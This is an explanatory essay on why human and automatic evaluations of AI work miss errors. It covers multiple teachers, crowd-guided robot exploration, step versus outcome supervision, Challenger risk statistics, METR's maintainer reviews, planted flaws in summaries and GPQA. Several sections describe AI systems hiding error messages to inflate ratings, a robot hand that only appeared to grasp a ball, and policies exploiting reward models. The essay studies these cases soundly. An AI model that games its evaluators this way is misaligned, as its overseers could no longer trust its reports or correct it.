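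When teachers specialise, asking the right one helps a lot. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four teachers who were each expert in a different part of a task. Sending each comparison to the most expert teacher instead of a random one raised the final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. But the program was given each teacher's areas of expertise in advance, which developers usually don't know about real people.

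Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable teacher can be more informative. A perfect teacher who compares two options always picks the better one, however small the gap between them. A teacher who sometimes mixes up similar options makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often the mistakes occur. In their simulations, the best strategy was to ask reliable teachers first to learn which option was better, then less reliable ones to learn by how much. This works only if the learner knows how reliable each teacher is and has the right formula for how mistakes depend on the gap. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out systematic bias.

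Freedman and colleagues let the program choose both when to ask a question and whom to ask. In their main test, which was simulated, the program recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, including one who answered at random and one who was nearly always right. The program learned the most accurate scores and earned the highest reward when it chose both the moment and the professor. When it chose only the moment and the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to find the best conference. Their bounds on how many questions the program needs are informative only if the teachers are right more than half the time, the same threshold as for random flips.

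With real evaluators, developers have to estimate reliability from the verdicts themselves. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) infer the most likely true preference for each pair of answers, then rate each evaluator by how well their choices match those preferences, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable evaluators agree, so a three-to-two vote counts for less than a five-to-zero vote. The researchers report better results than with standard methods.

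This kind of weighting should help against careless or random evaluators, but it has no obvious way to catch a mistake that most evaluators share, because it infers the "true" preference from their votes. If four people miss a convincing error and one expert notices it, the expert looks unreliable because she disagrees with the majority.

### Letting a crowd guide exploration

Developers can also limit what unreliable verdicts influence. A reward normally both defines success and guides the learner towards it. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates these two functions. In its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people's judgements affect only where a robot explores.

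The researchers specify a goal state, such as a kitchen in which certain doors are open. The robot tries things out and stores the states it reaches. People see pictures of two of these states and click on the one that looks closer to the goal, or on "I don't know". A model called the goal selector learns from their answers to estimate how far any state is from the goal. The robot then picks a state it has already reached, usually one with a low estimated distance, returns to it, and acts at random from there. This takes it to new states, and the cycle repeats.

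The robot learns its skills without using the human judgements. If it tries to open the microwave and opens a cabinet instead, its movements are still a correct demonstration of how to open the cabinet, and it can learn from them. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, works because the robot can observe which state it reached, so no person has to judge the attempt.

A wrong answer from the crowd sends the robot to a less useful place, but it does not teach the robot a wrong movement. The robot also chooses its starting points partly at random. It picks a state s with probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance to the goal), where α sets how closely the robot follows the goal selector, so it occasionally visits even states that the crowd wrongly dismissed. If people give bad answers or none, the robot learns more slowly but can still reach the goal. When developers instead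 use the crowd's answers as a reward, as in RLHF, the robot can get stuck at a state that people mistakenly rated highly. In MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Torne says that such a robot "would take the reward function too seriously".

Torne and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated tasks, including a maze and stacking blocks, with a program supplying the comparisons. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that was always given the best state to explore from, and it beat a method that turned the same kind of comparisons into a reward. When the researchers added noise to the comparisons, the robot took longer but still learned the task.

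The researchers then recruited 109 people in 13 countries to help a simulated robot open a slider, a microwave and a cabinet. The volunteers gave 2,678 answers, taking less than two minutes on average to give 30. The robot learned faster from these answers than from the program's, and better than in a run with 1,670 answers from only four people. The crowd was less ordinary than "non-expert" suggests, since the researchers recruited acquaintances and 39% of the volunteers had a graduate or professional degree. But their education probably mattered little, because the question required no knowledge of robotics.

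With HuGE, real robot arms also learned to move objects and to draw the letter U, after five imperfect demonstrations of each task. MIT EECS attributes the feedback in these tests to the crowd too, but according to the paper's appendix, a single annotator gave the feedback for each task, about 130 answers for moving objects and 150 for drawing.

HuGE depends on a goal that someone can specify and a state that the robot can observe. A person can easily provide a picture of an open cabinet, but not of a correct proof that nobody has found yet. The method makes errors in guidance less harmful, but someone still has to define success correctly.

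### Judging outcomes and judging steps

If a single verdict contains too little information, developers can ask for more verdicts. Outcome supervision gives the learner feedback only on the whole attempt, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes two advantages of process supervision: it shows where an attempt went wrong, and it doesn't reward mistakes in a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

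*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback for language models. The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. One model produced many solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. They got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, although the first needed only the final answers, which are one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per question, and the second needed hundreds of tokens per question.

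The two models differed in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the other. For example, when asked how many masks a man uses in two days, the outcome-trained model correctly answered 12 but wrote that there are "2 days in a day". The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators did not always agree. If both had to see a mistake for it to count, the rates were 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the other. If only one had to see it, they were 31.7% and 18.0%.

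Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of feedback. For the step-level model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. They had a reference solution to compare it with, which made the task easier than judging unfamiliar work. The other model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched the step labels more often than the outcome labels (85% against 77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

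In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for judging steps on harder competition problems. Their system solved 78% of a representative set of problems, but its reward model needed 800,000 human labels on individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites their work as evidence that step-level supervision beats checking outcomes alone.

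Such labels are expensive, so developers now commonly generate them automatically. One way is to have a model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it gets the right answer. In the 20-step example, the model succeeds 35% of the time if the first ten steps are right and never if they contain a mistake, so a few dozen attempts would tell the two cases apart. But real models sometimes recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which makes the cases harder to distinguish. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that two other methods, which learn step scores from verdicts on whole solutions, often fail to locate the wrong step.

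Step-level reward models also make errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking steps with a program instead of a trained model. This is possible only where someone can state formally what each step must satisfy.

### Automatically checked outcomes

By 2025, much of the field had gone back to judging outcomes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rewards the model if its final answer matches an answer key or its code passes a set of tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made this approach popular, and Gupta and Joshi write that the approach now underpins most open reasoning models. *RAPID* (2025), which describes a training method for small models, also rewards only the final answer, and cites DeepSeek's experience that it is hard to predict whether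 an unfinished solution is on the right track.

In the experiment with reversed rewards, a model of only 7 billion parameters trained with no reversals rose from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500. Lightman and colleagues had reached 78% on the same problems with 800,000 labels on individual steps. The two systems started from different models, so these scores are not a fair comparison of outcome and step feedback. The starting score is also so low that part of the gain may come from learning to write answers in a form that the checker accepts. Still, a yes or no on the final answer was enough to reach nearly the same level.

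Verdicts with so little information work here because a program can give millions of them at almost no cost, whereas people would have to be paid for each. The model still has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries and writes eight answers at a time, all eight are wrong in 92% of cases, and it learns nothing from comparing them. If it never solves the problem, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that it never will, because this kind of training can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes.

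Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In mathematics, they mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors raised a model's score from 51.82 to 54.46 in one experiment, so the errors had hindered its learning but not prevented it. Tests for code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept faulty programs.

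Some of these errors come from the people who prepared the checks. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time, so rerunning the checker does not help.

Developers are now extending the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where there is often no answer key. They use AI judges and lists of criteria instead. A judge can be wrong about an answer or apply criteria that miss what matters.

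## What a visible success leaves unchecked

The space shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986, and every crew returned safely. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A spectator who had called each of the first 24 flights a success would have been right every time, but would still have known little about the risk of the next one.

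The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the disaster to a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to keep hot gas from leaking out. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to reach the seals. But NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, and inspectors found a partly burned seal as early as the second. By January 1986 they had found damage or signs of heating on booster seals from 14 of the 24 flights.

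Spectators could not see this damage. Managers knew about it but wrongly concluded from each safe return that it was tolerable. According to the Rogers Commission, a NASA manager began to describe some erosion as "allowable" in September 1984. A laboratory test had shown that a seal still worked with 0.095 inches missing, and engineers had calculated that gas would never remove more than 0.090 inches. NASA kept flying even after one seal lost 0.171 inches in April 1985.

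In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized the reasoning behind these decisions. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not expect any crack.

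### Why 24 successes prove so little

Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of disaster, and that one flight's result does not affect another's. The chance of 24 successes in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

So 24 flights without a loss do not rule out a failure rate of almost 12%. For n successes and no failures, a common approximation of this upper limit is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report that none of their patients had a certain complication. They give it for more than 30 cases, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors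 in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate when n is large. For 24 flights it gives 12.5%, which is slightly too high.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 straight successes was 79% under the engineers' estimate and 99.98% under the managers'. Because the record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, it was almost no help in choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

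It would have taken 299 flights without a loss to rule out a risk of 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to rule out anything above 1 in 100,000. At one launch a day, 300,000 flights would take about 820 years.

NASA had better evidence than its own short record. The range safety officer, who estimated the risk from past rocket flights, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He also pointed out that a machine with a substantial risk of failure usually shows trouble before it fails. None of the first 24 shuttle flights failed, but the damaged seals were a warning of this kind. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

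The calculation also assumes that the next flight will be like the earlier ones, but Challenger's last flight was colder. The joint was at 31°F (about −1°C) at launch, whereas the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F (about 12°C). *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol's engineers warned the night before launch that cold could freeze the seals, but managers rejected a delay.

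The managers did look at temperature that night, but compared only the flights with seal damage. The temperatures of those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The Rogers Commission counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300.

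### Other things a success can hide

A single success can also hide damage that causes harm later. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle still reached orbit as planned, so a spectator would have called the launch a success, but the shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days later.

Side effects happen at the same time as the success, but somewhere the evaluator isn't looking. If a weedkiller leaves a perfect lawn but kills the fish in the neighbour's pond, an evaluator who inspects only the lawn will approve the weedkiller.

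Some defects in the thing an evaluator checks don't change the result of the check. Security holes in software are often like this. In 2022, Perry and colleagues at Stanford asked 47 people to write short programs, some of them with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. One task was to write code that encrypts and decrypts a message. An obvious test is to encrypt a message, decrypt it and see whether it comes back unchanged, but a program can pass that test even if its encryption is very easy to break. People with the assistant wrote less secure code overall than people without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

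That study was small and the assistant is long obsolete, but newer models have also written working code with security holes. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues gave models 392 programming tasks for web servers and then attacked the programs that worked. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of those programs. Experts had prepared the attacks in advance, so the researchers did not have to find each hole by reading the code.

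### Code that passes its tests

Two comparisons by METR, which measures what AI models can do, show how much ordinary tests leave out. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts.

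METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, so the agent had still done much of the work.

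The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the main function worked, since all 11 submissions that failed them had a fault in it. But poor formatting was about equally common in submissions that passed and those that failed. These rates are rough because there were only 15 submissions, and METR's reviewers were not the maintainers who decide which code the projects accept.

For its second comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software problems and automatic tests check the results. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

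Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also showed them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

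Some of the rejected patches passed the tests without fixing the original problem. Others fixed it but broke other parts of the program. Maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality. Verbose code that ignores a project's conventions may run correctly but make later changes harder, though how much of it to tolerate is partly a matter of taste.

METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are imprecise because the benchmark contains a narrow range of task lengths.

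Despite the gap, the models may be capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt at each patch, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figures are also weak evidence of how good agents are now.

A test score can mislead for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. If they have, a correct patch does not show that they could solve a new problem. OpenAI also notes that tests written to check one particular change can reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems,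 and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

If developers train a model on verdicts like these, it can learn to improve what the evaluator sees instead of the work itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, the AI system knows everything that happened, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log. The evaluator considers each course of events s that could have produced it and rates the result by its expected value:

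apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o, and G(s) is the true value of s. RLHF rewards the policy for apparent value, although the developers want true value.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. To see how this goes wrong, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −10, and an untouched computer 0. An attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The evaluator can recognise a success or a visible error, but if the log shows neither, she thinks there is a 90% chance the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance it hid an error. She therefore rates an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

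| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −4 | −4 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −4 | 2.3 |

The assistant should leave the computer alone, but training on this evaluator's ratings teaches it to try anyway and hide its failures. It need not intend to deceive anyone, because hiding errors gets it a higher rating. The evaluator allows for hidden errors but underestimates how often they occur. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, which they consider unrealistic.

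They call the assistant's behaviour deceptive inflation because it makes its work look better than it is. An assistant can also do something wasteful just to make a good impression, such as filling the log with needless detail, which they call overjustification. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that maximises apparent value but not true value must show at least one of these behaviours.

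Developers could correct for the missing information if they knew what the evaluator believed. In the installation example, her rating of an empty log gives the equation −1 = 0.9u + 0.1f, where u is the value of an untouched computer and f is the value of a hidden failure. If they learn from another case that u is 0, they can calculate that f is −10, even though she has never knowingly seen a hidden failure. Without that other case, many pairs of values would fit her rating. Lang and colleagues show that enough feedback can remove this ambiguity in some cases but not in others.

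*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the same idea to the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If developers know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat her approval as a reward for grasping rather than for hovering in front of the camera. Such beliefs are hard to specify in practice, so Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent them, but they have not tested this. The white lines that OpenAI's researchers added to the picture were a much simpler solution for the robot hand.

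A more direct approach is to check the whole record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and report any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the report against the record. The monitor earns c points for correctly exposing deception, earns nothing for correctly reporting none, and loses c points for a wrong or unsupported report. When the verifier confirms deception, the agent loses reward.

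The method still works if the verifier makes some mistakes. A correct report always deserves at least c points more than an incorrect one, so if the verifier's average score for every report is off by less than c/2, correct reports still score higher on average. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving the evaluator. Li and colleagues tested the method on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, search and online shopping tasks. It reduced deception more than the best alternative did, and still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But a monitor can only find what the record contains, so it will miss any harm that the agent's work causes after the record ends.

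### Missing evidence or a hard judgement

Like Casper and colleagues, Lang and Forré separate missing evidence from a lack of competence to judge it. In principle, a simple way to tell these problems apart is to give the evaluator the missing evidence and see whether the verdict improves. Evidence can be enough even when the evaluator becomes no more skilled. Depth cues were enough for people to judge the robot hand correctly. A successful attack can reveal a security hole to someone who could not have found it in the code, and anyone who waited 16 days knew that Columbia's flight had failed.

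Sometimes the evidence is too expensive to collect. NASA could not fly 300,000 shuttles to test its managers' estimate, so it had to learn about the risk by examining the parts. Feynman explains that engineers developing an aircraft engine usually test the materials first, then components such as bearings, and only then the whole engine. They find most serious faults early, when they are cheap to fix. NASA instead designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once, which made faults harder to trace.

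Feynman had much more praise for the shuttle's flight software. Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections, then the complete system. A separate group then tested it as if they were a customer who distrusted the programmers. This group had found unexpected errors only about six times. The checks provided evidence that couldn't be obtained from a few dozen successful flights, but they required people who could judge the parts.

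Giving evaluators more evidence can also replace the problem of hidden errors with the problem of recognising them. METR's maintainers had the complete patch but needed their knowledge of the project to see that it would break something else. Similarly, if the user in the installation example received the full log, no error would be hidden from her, but she might still have to recognise the one line that mattered among thousands.

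## How evaluators do when correctness lies in the detail

A user with an assistant's full log has all the evidence of what it did, but she may still overlook the one line that matters. Readers can also miss something crucial in a proof, a contract or a long report when their verdict depends on details they have to check one by one. This checking is difficult for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

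Sometimes the reader lacks the knowledge needed to spot an error. Suppose a chatbot advises someone who takes lithium for bipolar disorder to use ibuprofen for a sore back. Most people would see nothing wrong, but a pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes dangerously. Anyone could find this online in a minute, but a reader who sees nothing odd about the advice has no reason to search.

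A reader may also know enough to judge a document but be unable to keep all its parts in mind. A contract may define "delivery" on page 3 as the day the goods leave the warehouse, then set a penalty on page 60 that makes sense only if delivery means the day they arrive. Both pages are easy to understand. But the reader notices the conflict only if she remembers the definition when she reaches the penalty, and people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once.

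Parts that are each correct can still fail to work together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the thrusters' effect in imperial units and another read the numbers as metric. An engineer who checked the arithmetic of either program alone could have found nothing wrong. Work with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2), and doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Good design reduces the number of pairs someone has to check by limiting which parts can affect each other.

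Evaluators also run out of time. At five minutes a step, a 50-step argument takes more than four hours to check. An evaluator with 50 minutes can check ten steps, so if one step is wrong and she picks her ten at random, she has a 20% chance of checking it. More time or more evaluators would solve that problem, but not a lack of knowledge. Ten people who have never heard of the interaction between lithium and ibuprofen will approve advice to take the two together as readily as one person would.

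### A 50-step argument

Suppose a reader judges each step of an argument correctly 98% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. Her chance of judging all 50 steps correctly is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to be right about 99.9% of steps.

The figure of 36% usually overstates the problem, because she can misjudge a step and still reach the right verdict on the argument. If every step is sound, any mistake is a false alarm, and she wrongly rejects the argument 64% of the time. But if one step is wrong, she catches that step 98% of the time. She can also remove most false alarms cheaply. On average she flags only one sound step per argument, so she can afford to look at each flagged step again. If the second look is as accurate as the first and independent of it, she does much better:

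| | Approves an argument with no errors | Catches the wrong step if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 36% | 98% |
| Second look at flagged steps | 98% | 96% |

A real second look will help less than this, since a reader who misunderstood a step once may misunderstand it again.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. A reader might make no mistakes on nine arguments out of ten, but misjudge a fifth of the steps in the tenth because she doesn't know the subject. She would also be right about 98% of steps overall, but she would judge all 50 steps correctly in 90% of arguments, instead of the 36% expected if her mistakes were independent. And some wrong steps are harmless, such as a slip in an example that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

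An evaluator can judge 98% of steps correctly and still be useless. If one step in 50 is wrong, an evaluator who approves every step without reading it reaches that accuracy but misses every error. Accuracy per step is therefore not very informative unless we also know what share of the wrong steps the evaluator catches. Researchers can measure that share only if they know where the errors are, for example because they planted them.

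### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Casper and colleagues cite it as one of three papers supporting the claim that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well.

The OpenAI researchers asked paid labellers to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, which were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, usually in two to ten sentences. For each question, the labellers judged three kinds of summary: one written by an AI model, one written honestly by a person, and a misleading one by the same person, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also described the flaws they had planted,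 which gave the researchers an answer key.

Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques by the model that had written the AI summaries and could adopt, edit or ignore them. None of the labellers had read the text before. The researchers set no time limit and told labellers to work long enough to cover every possible critique in at least 90% of cases.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
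|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Planted flaws missed | 73% | 55% |
| Model-written summaries in which labellers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Labellers' critiques that the author of the misleading summary judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers working alone missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws. The share of false positives may have been lower, because a labeller who missed the planted flaw could still have marked the summary down for something else. Each of the two detection rates has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gain is about two and a half times its own standard error.

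Labellers with AI critiques found about 50% more flaws overall than those who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged almost the same share of critiques valid in both groups, which suggests that labellers shown eight ready-made criticisms did not simply accept bad ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor problems, often omissions, but labellers also found more major and critical errors.

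These results are weaker evidence for a fundamental limit than they first appear. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summarisation "is not actually a difficult task". People understand it well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. That they missed most planted flaws even here might suggest that they would do worse on harder work, but the labellers were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their critiques, so some may never have reached the passage that exposed the flaw. They could evidently recognise many of the flaws once AI critiques pointed them out, and the model that wrote those critiques was no more capable than they were, so their difficulty was in finding the flaws.

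Even with the model's help, the labellers missed 55% of the planted flaws. The model could not always point out what they had missed, and Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at detecting flawed answers than at explaining the flaws. This gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Later trials of AI assistance used harder tasks.

### Questions that a web search does not settle

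Anyone able to read the text could have spotted the flaws in the summaries, but some errors take years of training to recognise. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues at New York University published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They designed the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that someone from outside the field could not simply look up the answer. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would allow a physicist to tell them apart.

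A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. After the writer revised the question, another specialist tried the new version, and so did three skilled people from other fields, who had access to the web. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* credits this design with establishing that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. The non-experts spent an average of more than 35 minutes per question and could earn large bonuses for correct answers, so carelessness is not a good explanation for their mistakes.

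The specialists got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. If we assume that the non-experts either knew an answer or guessed among all four options, they knew about 12% of the answers, even with half an hour and access to the whole web.

The specialists' score of 65% is partly due to flaws in the questions. In about a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the writer, the specialist later described a mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%. Some of the remaining 26% of questions may have had wrong or ambiguous answers, though the specialists could also have made mistakes they never noticed.

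GPQA measures how well people answer questions, which is close to, but not the same as, how well they judge an AI system's work. Someone who chooses among four options is in effect judging four proposed answers, but an evaluator would normally also see the system's reasoning, which could help or mislead her. The answers to GPQA's questions are also much harder to look up than most, so non-experts should do better on ordinary scientific questions.

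AI models have since overtaken the specialists. The best system that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, with 33 models at about 90% or higher. The Vals AI scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists did well and at most one of the three non-experts was right. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* gives 69.7% as the human expert baseline for this subset. Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because the scores have stopped distinguishing them.

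An expert's disagreement is weaker evidence that a model is wrong when the model is more accurate than the expert. Suppose a specialist is right about 70% of such questions and a model about 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They give different answers a third of the time, and the model is right in 86% of those cases. Training the model on the specialist's corrections would make it worse. The specialist can still be useful if she has more time, consults colleagues or runs an experiment, but her unaided judgment is no longer good enough to grade the answers.

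### Rating an answer sentence by sentence

When a long answer has too many parts to judge at once, evaluators can judge the parts separately. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested whether this makes doctors' judgements of medical answers more consistent. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions patients had asked on a health app, one from physicians and one each from the AI models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, with the rest of the answer in view.

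The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as people choosing ratings at random.

| What the physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the answer fits current medical knowledge | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance: it addresses the patient's question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
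| Risks: it mentions dangers and reasons to avoid a treatment | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Rating each sentence separately raised agreement on correctness but sharply lowered it on relevance. The apparent gain in agreement on risks is unreliable because it nearly disappears (0.27) when the sentence ratings are combined differently.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the evidence is. A physician can often tell from a sentence alone whether the maximum drug dose it states is correct, but the sentence's relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. To notice a missing warning, the physician has to work out what the answer should have contained. Labellers faced a similar difficulty with the summaries in OpenAI's experiment, and many of the flaws they found only with AI critiques were omissions.

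Rating individual sentences instead of whole answers also changed which answers scored highest for correctness. When the physicians rated whole answers, those written by other physicians scored 0.78 out of 1, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When they rated sentences, the physician-written answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physician-written answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and detail for correctness.

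Rating six sentences took nearly eight minutes per answer, compared with four minutes for rating the whole answer. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole and gave results close to those from six. Rating three sentences is a good way to compare two systems over many answers, but a poor way to approve a single answer. If an answer has eight sentences and one is wrong, a physician who checks three at random will miss the error 62.5% of the time. Even a physician who checks every sentence can miss errors that arise between sentences, for example in dosages.

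High agreement on correctness also does not show that the physicians caught errors. On a three-point scale, a kappa of 0.90 means that two raters gave the same rating about 93% of the time. But the physicians gave nearly all the sentences good ratings, with an average score of about 0.97. Two people who each approved a random 97% of sentences without reading them would agree 94% of the time. Bologna and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study cannot show what share of wrong sentences the physicians would have noticed.

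### How much expertise is enough

Longer work produces more disagreement, even among specialists. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five evaluators with advanced degrees, four of them in computer science, to judge AI-written research reports. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When two evaluators compared the same pair of reports, they agreed only 55% of the time. This count is strict because the researchers recorded a disagreement when one evaluator called a tie and the other had a preference.

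Some of this disagreement was about what makes a report good. One evaluator tended to prefer reports with better relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about whether the citations supported the claims. The reports were also often close in quality, and evaluators agreed much more when the researchers looked only at three systems whose reports clearly differed in quality.

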